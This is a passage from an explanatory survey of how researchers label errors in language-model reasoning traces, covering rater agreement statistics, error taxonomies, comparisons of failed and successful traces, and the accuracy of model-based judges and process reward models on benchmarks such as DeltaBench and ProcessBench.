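Reasoning models often try an approach and give it up. In the pen problem, a model might consider filling the bags one box at a time, notice that a box holds only 8 pens while a bag takes 9, and switch to another method. Yeadon and colleagues count this as exploration, and the rater marks nothing. If the model rejected the approach because it wrongly stated that "a box holds only 6 pens", the rater would mark that step, even if the model never used the number again. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when raters in a pilot study discussed their labels, so the researchers settled on this rule.

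They treat an error the same way even if the model later corrects it. If Trace A continued with "wait, 96 − 15 is 81" and ended with the right answer, 9, step 2 would still be the first error. BIG-Bench Mistake includes such a case in a word-sorting trace, where the model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", and the fifth gives all four words in the right order. The label puts the mistake at the fourth step, although the answer is correct.

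A label that marks only the first error in a trace doesn't show whether the model later caught it. DeltaBench's tags can record this, because raters mark where a reflection begins and whether it is correct. Researchers need this information to explain a failure, since an error the model has withdrawn is unlikely to be the cause.

The schemes treat missing justification differently. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a skipped derivation or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error in itself. If a trace skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, the rater marks the wrong step. Pham and colleagues count any claim that the supplied documents don't support as an error, even if it is true and the model brought it in from elsewhere. Their rule is suited to checking whether a model kept to its sources. Yeadon and colleagues' rule is suited to physics solutions, which would be very long if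 they justified every line.

Irrelevant statements are easier to handle. Yeadon and colleagues accept them if they are true and mark them as errors if they are false. If a model solving the pen problem remarked in passing that 96 is a square number, a rater would have to mark the remark. This rule is simple, but it means some marked errors could not have affected the answer.

### Choosing raters and settling disagreements

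The skill that raters need depends on the task. Tyen et al. used raters without special expertise because they had picked tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous and anyone could spot them. He et al. recruited graduates in the relevant subjects, including 29 mathematicians with a master's or doctorate, and spent about $15 on each trace. The audio raters were members of the research team, and Yeadon et al. used physicists.

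| Scheme | What raters label | Raters per trace | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Steps, up to the first error | At least 3 | The majority label stands |
| He and colleagues | Every section, with four tags | 3, then 2 reviewers | Reviews, spot checks and revision |
| Pham and colleagues | Every step, with the kind of error | 2 | Another annotator decides after a discussion |
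| Zhao and colleagues | Every step, with the kind of error | 2, mainly where two models disagreed | A third rater; without a majority, the trace is dropped |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The answer and the first false step | 1 physicist for most traces, plus two models | The lead author decides |

A majority vote works when most raters are likely to be right. On a hard physics question, two of three raters might miss an error that only the other knows enough to see, so a vote could remove the correct label. Asking one person to decide avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on that person.

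Yeadon and colleagues took their labels from physicists and from language models. The physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces and lacked the resources to cover the rest. Before the researchers excluded some questions, the physicists had completed 204 annotations on 198 traces, so nearly all of those traces had only one human reader. Independently, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all the traces, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and resolved the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label, though he consulted other models during this stage. In the final set, 42 traces had a label he set.

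Hiding the source of each label prevents bias toward human or machine judgments, but it can't replace a second expert. For the 63 traces that no physicist had labeled, the reference labels depend on the models and the lead author.

Raters can also be influenced by knowing the answer. Zhao and colleagues showed their raters both the correct answer and the model's answer, and told them not to infer evidence from the final answer alone. Yeadon and colleagues also had the reference answers when they built their standard, and warn that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in traces that end correctly. Knowing the answer could affect all the raters, so they could agree closely and still miss the same error.

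### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. When errors are rare, this share can be high even if the raters often disagree about which steps are errors. For example, if two raters each mark 10 of the same 100 steps as errors, but only 5 of the marked steps match, they still agree on 90% of the steps.

| | Rater 2 marks an error | Rater 2 marks none | Total |
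|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 marks an error** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Rater 1 marks none** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 steps, but in 85 of those neither saw a problem. At least one rater marked a problem in the other 15 steps, and both did in only 5, or a third.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

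Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same number of marks but placed them at random. In the example, both raters would mark a given step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That makes *p*ₑ = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These raters' kappa was below 0.5.

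Kappa depends strongly on how common errors are. If each rater marked 50 of 100 steps as errors and 45 of those were the same, they would again agree on 90% of the steps. But chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappa between a dataset with many errors and one with few, even if the raters are equally careful.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more, when not every rater labels every item, or when some disagreements are worse than others, as on a scale from 1 to 5. It starts from disagreement instead:

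α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, based on all raters' pooled labels. For the 100 steps above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Tyen and colleagues reported alpha because they had at least three raters for each trace. Pham and colleagues used pairs of raters, so they reported kappa.

### How far raters agree

Published figures for agreement between raters range from almost perfect to little better than chance. The lowest are in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models whether a conclusion follows from a premise, then had two annotators classify the traces by style of reasoning (formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed) rather than look for errors.

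| Study | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Mistakes in simple tasks | Alpha | 0.979 to 0.998 |
| Pham and colleagues | Whether the source supports a step | Kappa | 0.82 |
| Pham and colleagues | The kind of error | Kappa | 0.75 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Whether the final answer is right | Share of pairs that agree | 0.930 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Whether the trace contains an error | Share of pairs that agree | 0.859 |
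| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | The exact first false step | Share of pairs that agree | 0.434 |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Style of a reasoning model's traces | Kappa | 0.29 |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Style of a non-reasoning model's traces | Kappa | 0.15 |

The agreement figures from the physics pilot are not corrected for chance, so comparing them directly with the kappas would be misleading. But the pilot's 0.859 agreement on whether a trace contains an error can be roughly converted to a kappa. In the main study, 107 of the 237 traces contained an error. If errors were about as common in the pilot, two raters would agree about half the time by chance, and 0.859 would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.7, somewhat below Pham and colleagues' 0.82.

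The share of steps on which two raters agreed can also be calculated from their kappa. In Pham and colleagues' data, 29% to 49% of the steps are unfaithful to the source, depending on where the questions came from. If both raters marked steps as unfaithful at rates in this range, a kappa of 0.82 means that they agreed on 91% to 93% of the steps. That is only slightly more than the 90% agreement in the worked example, where kappa was 0.44.

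Some of the variation in agreement comes from the task. Anyone can check whether a sorted list is missing a word, but a physicist may have to work through a derivation before deciding whether an equation applies. Raters on the physics questions could also more easily disagree about where an error begins, because two neighboring steps were often both defensible choices. A wrong relation may be implicit in one step and written out in the next. Agreement in the pilot rose from 0.434 to 0.643 when the researchers counted adjacent steps as a match, though a looser criterion is also easier to meet by chance.

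The kind of label affects agreement at least as much. The raters in the pilot read the same 18 traces for all their judgments, so the drop from 0.859 to 0.434 can't come from harder traces or less able raters. Raters choose between two answers when they judge whether there is an error, but among many when they have to name a step. Agreement also falls when raters have to name the kind of error, as Pham and colleagues' figures show.

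Physicists and models in the main physics study showed a similar pattern. They agreed on 95.6% of the answers and, for 79.3% of the traces, on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if they had picked at random, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. So another competent reader might well have chosen a different step from the one labeled in a dataset as the first error in a physics solution. Labels for whether a solution contains any error are considerably more reliable.

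In the pilot, raters also judged the coherence of each trace and the type of error, but Yeadon and colleagues dropped both labels. For coherence, 92.2% of the 103 judgments had the same value. Two raters who chose that value 92.2% of the time without reading the traces would agree on at least 85% of them, so the label carried almost no information. For the type of error, two categories accounted for 74.5% of the judgments.

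Ozeki and colleagues examined why their annotators disagreed. One trace concerns whether "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". This inference is valid in standard formal logic, but most people reject it. The trace discusses the health risks of burning plastic and also mentions the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q". One annotator labeled the reasoning everyday and the other labeled it mixed. Both labels are reasonable, because the trace contains both kinds of argument and the instructions called for a single label.

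Each annotator had also noted whether a trace contained explicit signs of formal logic, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these notes by a fixed rule. For example, a trace with only logical signs counted as formal, and one with both logical and everyday signs counted as a conflict. Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the non-reasoning model. They conclude that annotators of the reasoning model's traces mostly saw the same signs but combined them differently, whereas the non-reasoning model's traces were themselves ambiguous. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 34 traces from each model and the categories changed between the two calculations.

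The effect of the raters themselves is harder to isolate. Pham and colleagues trained their four annotators on the categories, and Yeadon and colleagues gave the six raters in their pilot a training video and nine worked examples. None of these studies had raters with different amounts of training or knowledge label the same traces under the same rules, so the figures can't show how much either affects agreement.

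### Selection and disputed traces

Agreement also depends on which traces are included. In the example with 100 steps, the raters disagreed on 10. Suppose the researchers drop 6 of these as too ambiguous, 3 in each direction. The raters now agree on 90 of 94 steps, or about 96%, and kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.69, although neither rater has changed a label.

Researchers often have good reasons to discard material. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, dropped 11 flawed or ambiguous questions during labeling. Pham and colleagues' two annotators decided whether a trace was suitable before they labeled its steps. He and colleagues gave some traces to more than one group of raters and required revisions when the labels weren't consistent enough. Agreement measured after such revisions partly reflects discussion between raters, so it would overstate how well they agree when working alone.

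To select traces, Zhao and colleagues first had two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, label every one. Two people then checked a sample of 200 traces on which the models had agreed completely, and agreed with each other on over 95% of the error positions and over 85% of the error types. Those traces were probably the easiest in the collection, so the figures are weak evidence about agreement on the rest. Where the models disagreed strongly, the researchers first removed traces with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable model labels. They also dropped any trace that three human raters labeled in three inconsistent ways.

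Pham and colleagues instead filled their test set with traces on which three model judges had disagreed, to make it difficult. This makes their kappa of 0.82 more impressive, although the annotators' suitability check may have removed some of the hardest cases.

It is reasonable to drop traces from a benchmark if nobody can label them consistently, since scoring a model against an arbitrary answer would be unfair. Dropping them is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain failures, because the discarded traces may include real failures that competent readers could not attribute to any particular step. A dataset without those failures makes errors look easier to locate than they are.

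## What raters find in failed and successful traces

After raters mark the errors in a set of traces, researchers usually sort the errors by type and count them to learn what the model does badly. Many of these counts cover only failed traces, so they can't show whether an error is just as common in successful ones. If it is, it can't explain why some attempts fail and others don't.

### Sorting errors by the repair they need

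In an early study, Wei and colleagues read 100 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, answered questions from GSM8K. Half of the traces led to right answers. The researchers sorted the other half, which led to wrong answers, by how much of each trace would have to change to make it correct.

In 46% of the failures (23 traces), a small repair would have fixed the reasoning. The model had made an arithmetic slip that a calculator would fix, put the wrong numbers into an equation, or left out one step. The other 54% (27 traces) had major errors, where the model had misunderstood the question or its steps didn't follow from one another.

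In the pen problem, 96 − 15 = 71 is a calculator error. If the model did not subtract the faulty pens and so answered 10, its reasoning would be missing one step. If it counted the faulty pens instead of the good ones, that would be a misunderstanding of the question.

Of the 50 right answers, 48 came with sound reasoning and two were correct by coincidence. In this small sample, a bad trace almost always meant a wrong answer.

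Wei and colleagues also asked why larger models do better. They read 45 wrong traces from a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and found that 20 showed a misunderstanding, 18 lacked one step, and 7 had other faults, such as invented facts or endless repetition. The 540-billion-parameter version fixed a substantial portion of each type. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues said this was consistent with models gaining both understanding and logical skill as they grow, though they noted that larger models often receive more training computation too.

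The evidence for that explanation is weak, because a more accurate model has to fix many errors of some kind. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 56.9% between the two versions, so the larger one must have solved at least 38% of the problems the smaller one failed. If we grouped the smaller model's failures by the first letter of the question, the larger model would probably have solved many of the problems in most groups. The results would link size to a particular skill only if one type of error shrank faster than the others.

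### Splitting each step into premise and conclusion

Wei and colleagues gave each failed trace a single error type, which is too coarse for logic puzzles, where a trace may contain twenty deductions. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, developed a finer scheme for 274 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match items such as dates and places. They treated each sentence as a step and judged its premise and conclusion separately. To find the categories, they read traces from five models in batches of 30 and stopped at 150, when no new kinds of error appeared.

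*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same scheme under different names. It takes 25 well-known puzzles and adds 149 variants whose changed details lead to a different answer. "Phantom recall" is when a model repeats the familiar solution and so gets the variant wrong.

| Premise | Conclusion | Tyagi and colleagues | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | In the pen problem |
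|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Right premise, right conclusion | Logically sound step | 96 pens less 15 leaves 81 |
| Sound | Wrong | Right premise, wrong conclusion | Deductive failure | 96 pens less 15 leaves 71 |
| Flawed | Wrong | Wrong premise, wrong conclusion | Compounded failure | 71 good pens fill seven bags |
| Flawed | Right | Wrong premise, right conclusion | Fortuitous correctness | 83 good pens fill nine bags |
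| Any | None | No conclusion | Declarative statement | Each bag holds 9 pens |

Trace B contains all three categories of error, although the model made only one mistake, in the multiplication. The product 12 × 8 = 98 is a wrong conclusion from a sound premise, 98 − 15 = 83 is a wrong conclusion from a flawed premise, and "nine bags" is a right conclusion from a flawed premise.

Both schemes also record why a premise or conclusion is faulty. A premise may distort a clue, rest on an unsupported assumption, or repeat an earlier error. A true premise may also count as "flawed" if it is too weak to support the conclusion. A conclusion may be wrong because the premise was wrong, because the model failed to rule out some options, or because of another reasoning error.

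Tyagi and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scheme to all 1,370 traces (five models on 274 puzzles). It agreed with the researchers on about 86% of the steps in a sample of 20 traces. More than 55% of the steps by Google's Gemini Pro drew no conclusion, and more than 46% of GPT-4's drew a correct conclusion from a correct premise. In the most common errors, the premise was correct but the reasoning or elimination was faulty.

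Most steps contained no error, yet even GPT-4, the best of the five models, solved only 14 of the 274 puzzles. Tyagi and colleagues explain that sound steps came mainly in the first half of a trace and errors in the second half, where they led to wrong answers. The number of steps also matters, since GPT-4 used about 20 per puzzle. If each step independently had a 90% chance of being sound, only about 12% of traces would be free of errors.

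Mukhopadhyay and colleagues analyzed 50 traces, ten from each of five open-source models. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 71% of the time. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values among the models.

| Label | Share |
|---|---|
| **All steps** | |
| Logically sound | 46–51% |
| Deductive or compounded failure | 25–35% |
| Declarative statement | 17–19% |
| Fortuitous correctness | under 6% |
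| **Errors in premises** | |
| Too little evidence | 24–27% |
| Unsupported assumption | 21–23% |
| Distorted or invented clue | 18–22% |
| Earlier error carried forward | 17–20% |
| Assumption wrongly derived | 13–15% |
| **Errors in conclusions** | |
| Failure to rule out options | 33–38% |
| Other faulty reasoning | 27–29% |

The remaining errors in conclusions came from a flawed premise. The paper gives their share as 5–38%, but the other two groups' shares leave at least 33%, so the 5 is probably a misprint.

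### Comparing failures with successes

Neither set of percentages separates traces that reached the right answer from those that didn't. The grid puzzles had hardly any successes to compare. Without that comparison, the percentages show which errors are common but not which are associated with failure.

Suppose 60% of a model's failed traces contain an unsupported assumption. That looks like an important weakness. But if 60% of its successful traces contain one too, finding such an assumption tells us nothing about whether the trace will fail. If only 20% of the successful traces do, it triples the odds of failure:

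odds of failure given the error = odds of failure × (share of failures with the error / share of successes with the error)

For invalid traces on the hardest iGSM problems, the ratio in parentheses was about 3.

Even a high ratio doesn't establish a cause. Hard problems may produce both more unsupported assumptions and more failures, without the assumptions causing the failures. Researchers can reduce this confounding by comparing failed and successful traces from the same model on the same problem.

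A ratio of 1 can also mislead if the error type is too broad. Traces A and B both contain a calculation error, but only the one in trace A can explain a wrong answer. If a study found calculation errors equally often in failures and successes, some of them could still have caused failures. The study would need a narrower type, such as calculation errors that change the number of full bags.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* shows how much the results depend on which traces are compared. A program labeled each sentence in a trace by its role in solving the logic puzzle, such as checking a clause or backtracking (giving up an earlier assumption). The main comparison paired wrong traces by Llama 3 8B with right traces by Qwen3 14B on the same puzzle and prompt. This pairing produced much of the pattern described earlier, in which failed traces repeat similar operations and finish early. A supplementary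 comparison used wrong and right traces by the same model. Each cell below lists the value for wrong traces first.

| Feature | Llama 8B wrong, Qwen 14B right | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | OLMo 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per trace | 40.1 / 60.0 | 40.7 / 41.1 | 35.8 / 36.2 | 26.6 / 30.7 |
| Sentences that check clauses | 61% / 49% | 60% / 63% | 63% / 66% | 73% / 80% |
| Sentences that backtrack | 4% / 2% | 3.9% / 2.1% | 1.8% / 0.6% | 3.2% / 0.9% |
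| Rate of returning to a recent pattern of roles | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.74 |
| Variety in what comes next (entropy) | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.34 |

Most of the difference between Llama's failures and Qwen's successes disappears when failures and successes come from the same model, so much of it probably reflects how the two models write. The differences in checking and repetition even reverse. A model's wrong traces contain slightly less of both than its right traces, although for the two Llama models this could be due to chance. Variety is higher in wrong traces for some models and lower for others.

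The paper identifies only two differences between wrong and correct traces that hold for all three models. Wrong traces backtrack more and have slightly fewer sentences, though for the Llama models the difference in length is less than half a sentence. The difference in backtracking is larger in relative terms but is still less than one extra sentence per trace. The extra backtracking may also result from errors rather than cause them, since a model that has already made a mistake is more likely to run into a contradiction and backtrack.

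### Errors behind right answers

To compare failures with successes, raters have to look for errors in traces that reached the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measuring two error rates on GSM8K for several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The answer error is the share of all problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step is wrong.

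For each version, raters read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Two raters read each solution. The table gives the average share of solutions they marked, followed by the share that both marked and the share that at least one marked.

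| How the model learned, and how it chose among 96 attempts | Answer error | Trace error | Both raters | Either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own traces with right answers; most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| From human solutions; most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| From its own traces with right answers; scored by a second model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
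| From human solutions; scored by a second model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

The versions in the first two rows got almost the same share of answers wrong, but the one that learned from its own traces made far more errors on the way to right answers. Its training had rewarded any trace that ended correctly. One problem it solved asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found six masks a day and multiplied by two to get 12, but it justified the multiplication with the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

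The measured trace error depends heavily on the raters. Of the first version's traces in which at least one rater found an error, both raters found one in only a quarter. If the two raters marked errors equally often, that corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. For the version with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, the raters never both found a mistake in the same solution, so the whole figure comes from cases where they disagreed. The comparison in the first two rows is less sensitive to this disagreement. The version trained on its own traces has about 1.7 times as many trace errors as the one trained on human solutions, whether one rater or both must find the error.

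The rate also varies with the kind of question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) examined traces that a version of GPT-3 wrote for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In a random sample of 50 right answers, 22% had incorrect reasoning, compared with the 4% that Wei and colleagues found on GSM8K. One likely reason is that guessing the right option from a short list is easier than guessing the right number. The wrong answers often came with traces that were logical but lacked common sense, so a rater who checked only the logic would have missed the problem.

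*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern in medicine. It examines the rationales of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, and describes flaws that the model's expert-level accuracy conceals.

### What the errors behind right answers do

Of the 237 traces Yeadon and colleagues studied for their physics questions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a genuine error. Counting these errors doesn't show whether the right answers depended on them, so the researchers sorted the 24 traces by the part the error played in the solution.

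| Part the error played | Traces | Example from physics | Equivalent in the pen problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or repaired | 8 | The model gives a quantity the rank 1, later calculates the rank as *d*, and goes on from there | Writes 12 × 8 = 98, then corrects it to 96 |
| Side claim | 7 | The model misdescribes a wave's phase, but the question asks only for its amplitude | Remarks that 81 is a prime number |
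| Harmless to the result | 7 | A wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, appears twice and cancels out | Trace B |
| Undermines the argument | 2 | The model argues from the wrong property of a violin but gets the right direction of change | Subtracts 15 because "15 pens are already in bags" |

In the violin example, the question was whether a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude of the resonance decreases. The answer is correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

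In 22 of the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained an error, the error didn't undermine the argument for that answer. Only two of the 154 right answers (about 1%) lacked a valid supporting argument. If we counted all 24 as lucky guesses, we would overestimate the number by a factor of 12. These numbers are small, and Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such cases are.

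Trace B's error belongs with the seven that were harmless to the result, because its wrong product still gives nine bags. Raters could disagree about which errors belong in this group, though. In the other trace that Yeadon and colleagues counted as lacking a valid argument, the model had to count how many values in a list lie below 14. It wrongly inferred that two of them were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right, and another rater could reasonably have called this error harmless to the result also.

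Harmless errors also matter for reading failed traces. All 83 traces with wrong answers contained an error, and the raters marked the first one. Yeadon and colleagues didn't classify those errors by their role in the wrong answer. But if failed traces contain harmless errors as often as successful ones do, about 12 of the 83 would have at least one. The number could be higher, since questions that models fail are probably harder and give more opportunities for mistakes of every kind. Where a harmless error came before the one that caused the wrong answer, the raters would have marked the harmless one.

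The count of 24 depends on the labeling rules and on one person's judgment. The eight abandoned or repaired errors count only because the rules include false claims that the model later drops. The lead author set the label in 16 of the 24 traces after the physicists and models disagreed.

### Whether the categories describe the model or the scheme

There is a good deal of evidence that these categories reveal more about the people who designed them than about the models. The same error often fits more than one type. In one problem, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team of five players each, with a coach for each team. The smaller PaLM model found 40 players but added only four coaches, one per school, and answered 44 instead of 48. Wei and colleagues classed this as a missing step because the model never worked out that there were eight coaches, but it could equally have misunderstood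 "a coach for each team". Reclassifying such cases would change the split between minor and major errors even though the model stayed the same. Hand counts can also be wrong, and Wei and colleagues thank a reader for spotting a mistake in their original analysis.

The figures from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, which is whether the rater could tell the types of premise error apart. Five models with quite different abilities had almost the same mix of these errors. Qwen solved 74 of the 149 puzzle variants and Mistral only 33, yet the share of each type varied by no more than four percentage points across the models. The mix is also fairly even, with shares from 13% to 27%, where spreading the errors at random over the five types would give each 20%. The models may really share the same weaknesses, but the figures would look much the same if the rater had trouble distinguishing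 the types, and a 71% match with human labels leaves that possible.

Shares can mislead even when every label is right, because one kind of error can keep another from appearing. Suppose two models each miscalculate in 10% of the problems they understand, but one misreads far more problems than the other. For 100 problems, the failures would be:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the question | 40 | 10 |
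| Understands it but miscalculates | 6 | 9 |
| Miscalculations as a share of failures | 13% | 47% |

The stronger model is exactly as good at arithmetic as the weaker one, but it seems worse because it reaches the calculation more often.

This effect may be present in the results of two papers. *Masked Thought* (2024) tests a training method that hides parts of the reasoning from the model, and uses GPT-4 to sort the remaining errors into Wei and colleagues' types. Models trained this way made fewer errors of understanding and coherence, while minor errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The paper suggests that some of the minor errors appeared only because the major ones were gone. *Scheherazade* (2024), which uses conditions to link math problems, found only errors of understanding in its sample from GPT-4o but a wider range in OpenAI's o1-preview. It proposes that GPT-4o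 may misunderstand a question before it can write anything that contains another kind of error.

The objection is therefore strong against treating a table of error shares as a profile of a model, but weaker against comparisons that apply the same scheme to both sides and count errors per problem. In the results from Uesato and colleagues, changing how many raters had to find an error changed the rates a lot, but the difference between the two kinds of training remained.

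A category also becomes more credible if acting on it changes the outcome. *The Tell-Tale Trace* gives an example from puzzles that have no solution. When models wrongly claimed to have solved one, their traces contained more checking of candidate solutions and less searching for contradictions than traces that correctly ruled out a solution. The researchers took 52 of these failures by Llama 3 70B and told the model to split the puzzle into cases and look for a contradiction in each. This corrected 44 of the 52 answers, while simply asking the model to try again corrected only six.

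The difference is large, but the two prompts differed in more than the method they recommended. The successful prompt also told the model that the puzzle might have no solution, and none of the test puzzles had one. For these puzzles, the researchers scored only the verdict and didn't require a valid proof, so some of the 44 corrections may have come from the hint rather than a better search.

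## Using language models as raters

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce. The labels for DeltaBench cost He and colleagues roughly $18,500 in all. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 hours of expert work on about 1,300 university-level proofs. Few developers could pay people to read every failed trace on a large benchmark, so researchers increasingly give the job to another language model.

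### Prompted judges and process reward models

Some model raters are prompted judges, ordinary language models that receive a trace with instructions and write a verdict. Others are process reward models, which learn to score each step from step labels like those in PRM800K. A high score means the step is probably sound.

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the judges received the problem, the numbered trace and the human raters' definition of an error. They had to report whether any step contained an error, the number of the first faulty step, their confidence from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason. For Trace A in the pen problem, a good judge would report an error, name step 2, and explain that 96 − 15 is 81, not 71.

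A process reward model scores each step without giving a reason. For the four steps of Trace A it might return 0.97, 0.08, 0.35 and 0.20, and someone has to choose the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. He et al. doubted that cutoffs from datasets of short solutions would suit long traces, so they flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 16% of sections, however good or bad the reasoning was.

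Errors also accumulate when a rater judges a trace one step at a time. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of sound twelve-step traces. Yeadon and colleagues showed prompted judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. The judges correctly identified the first error in 19.6% of faulty traces, compared with 26.1% when they read the whole trace at once. Hiding the later steps may also have lowered their accuracy, so the repeated verdicts may not explain the difference.

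### Detection and localization

A rater can notice that a trace contains an error without finding the right step, so researchers measure the two abilities separately:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of faulty traces that the rater flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound traces that the rater doesn't flag.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 0.5.
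- **Exact localization** is the share of faulty traces in which the rater names the right first error. A missed error and a wrong step both count as failures.

Of the 237 physics traces, 107 contain an error. The table shows how well eight models performed as raters without a reference answer.

| Rater | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
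| Qwen3 32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall of the raters, catching 104 of the 107 faulty traces, but it also flagged 120 of the 130 sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. A rater that flags too much can still be useful if it is more confident about real errors, because we could then ignore its less confident flags. But for a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one sound trace, DeepSeek V4 Flash was more confident of an error in the faulty one only about 47% of the time.

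Balanced accuracy still gives full credit to a rater that flags a faulty trace for the wrong reason. ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions to math problems from grade school to olympiad level, uses a stricter score. The rater has to name the first error or report that there is none. If *a* is the share of faulty traces in which it names the right step, and *b* is the share of sound traces in which it reports no error, then

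F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of exact localization and specificity, so it is low whenever either is low. Even if DeepSeek V4 Flash had located every error it caught, its F1 on the physics traces would be only 0.14. The eight raters' average exact localization was 0.261 and their average specificity was 0.655, which give an F1 of about 0.37.

### Errors in long traces

F1 means something different in DeltaBench, where the rater has to find every faulty section of a long trace. It combines recall, the share of faulty sections that the rater marks, with precision, the share of marked sections that are faulty. He et al. calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the results, so DeltaBench and ProcessBench scores are not comparable.

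| Rater | Kind | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | Prompted judge | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |

These 2025 scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all of the raters. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the 23 raters tested, but most of the sections it marked as flawed were sound. Models trained to reason at length did no better than other models, and the larger of the two Qwen reward models did slightly worse than the smaller.

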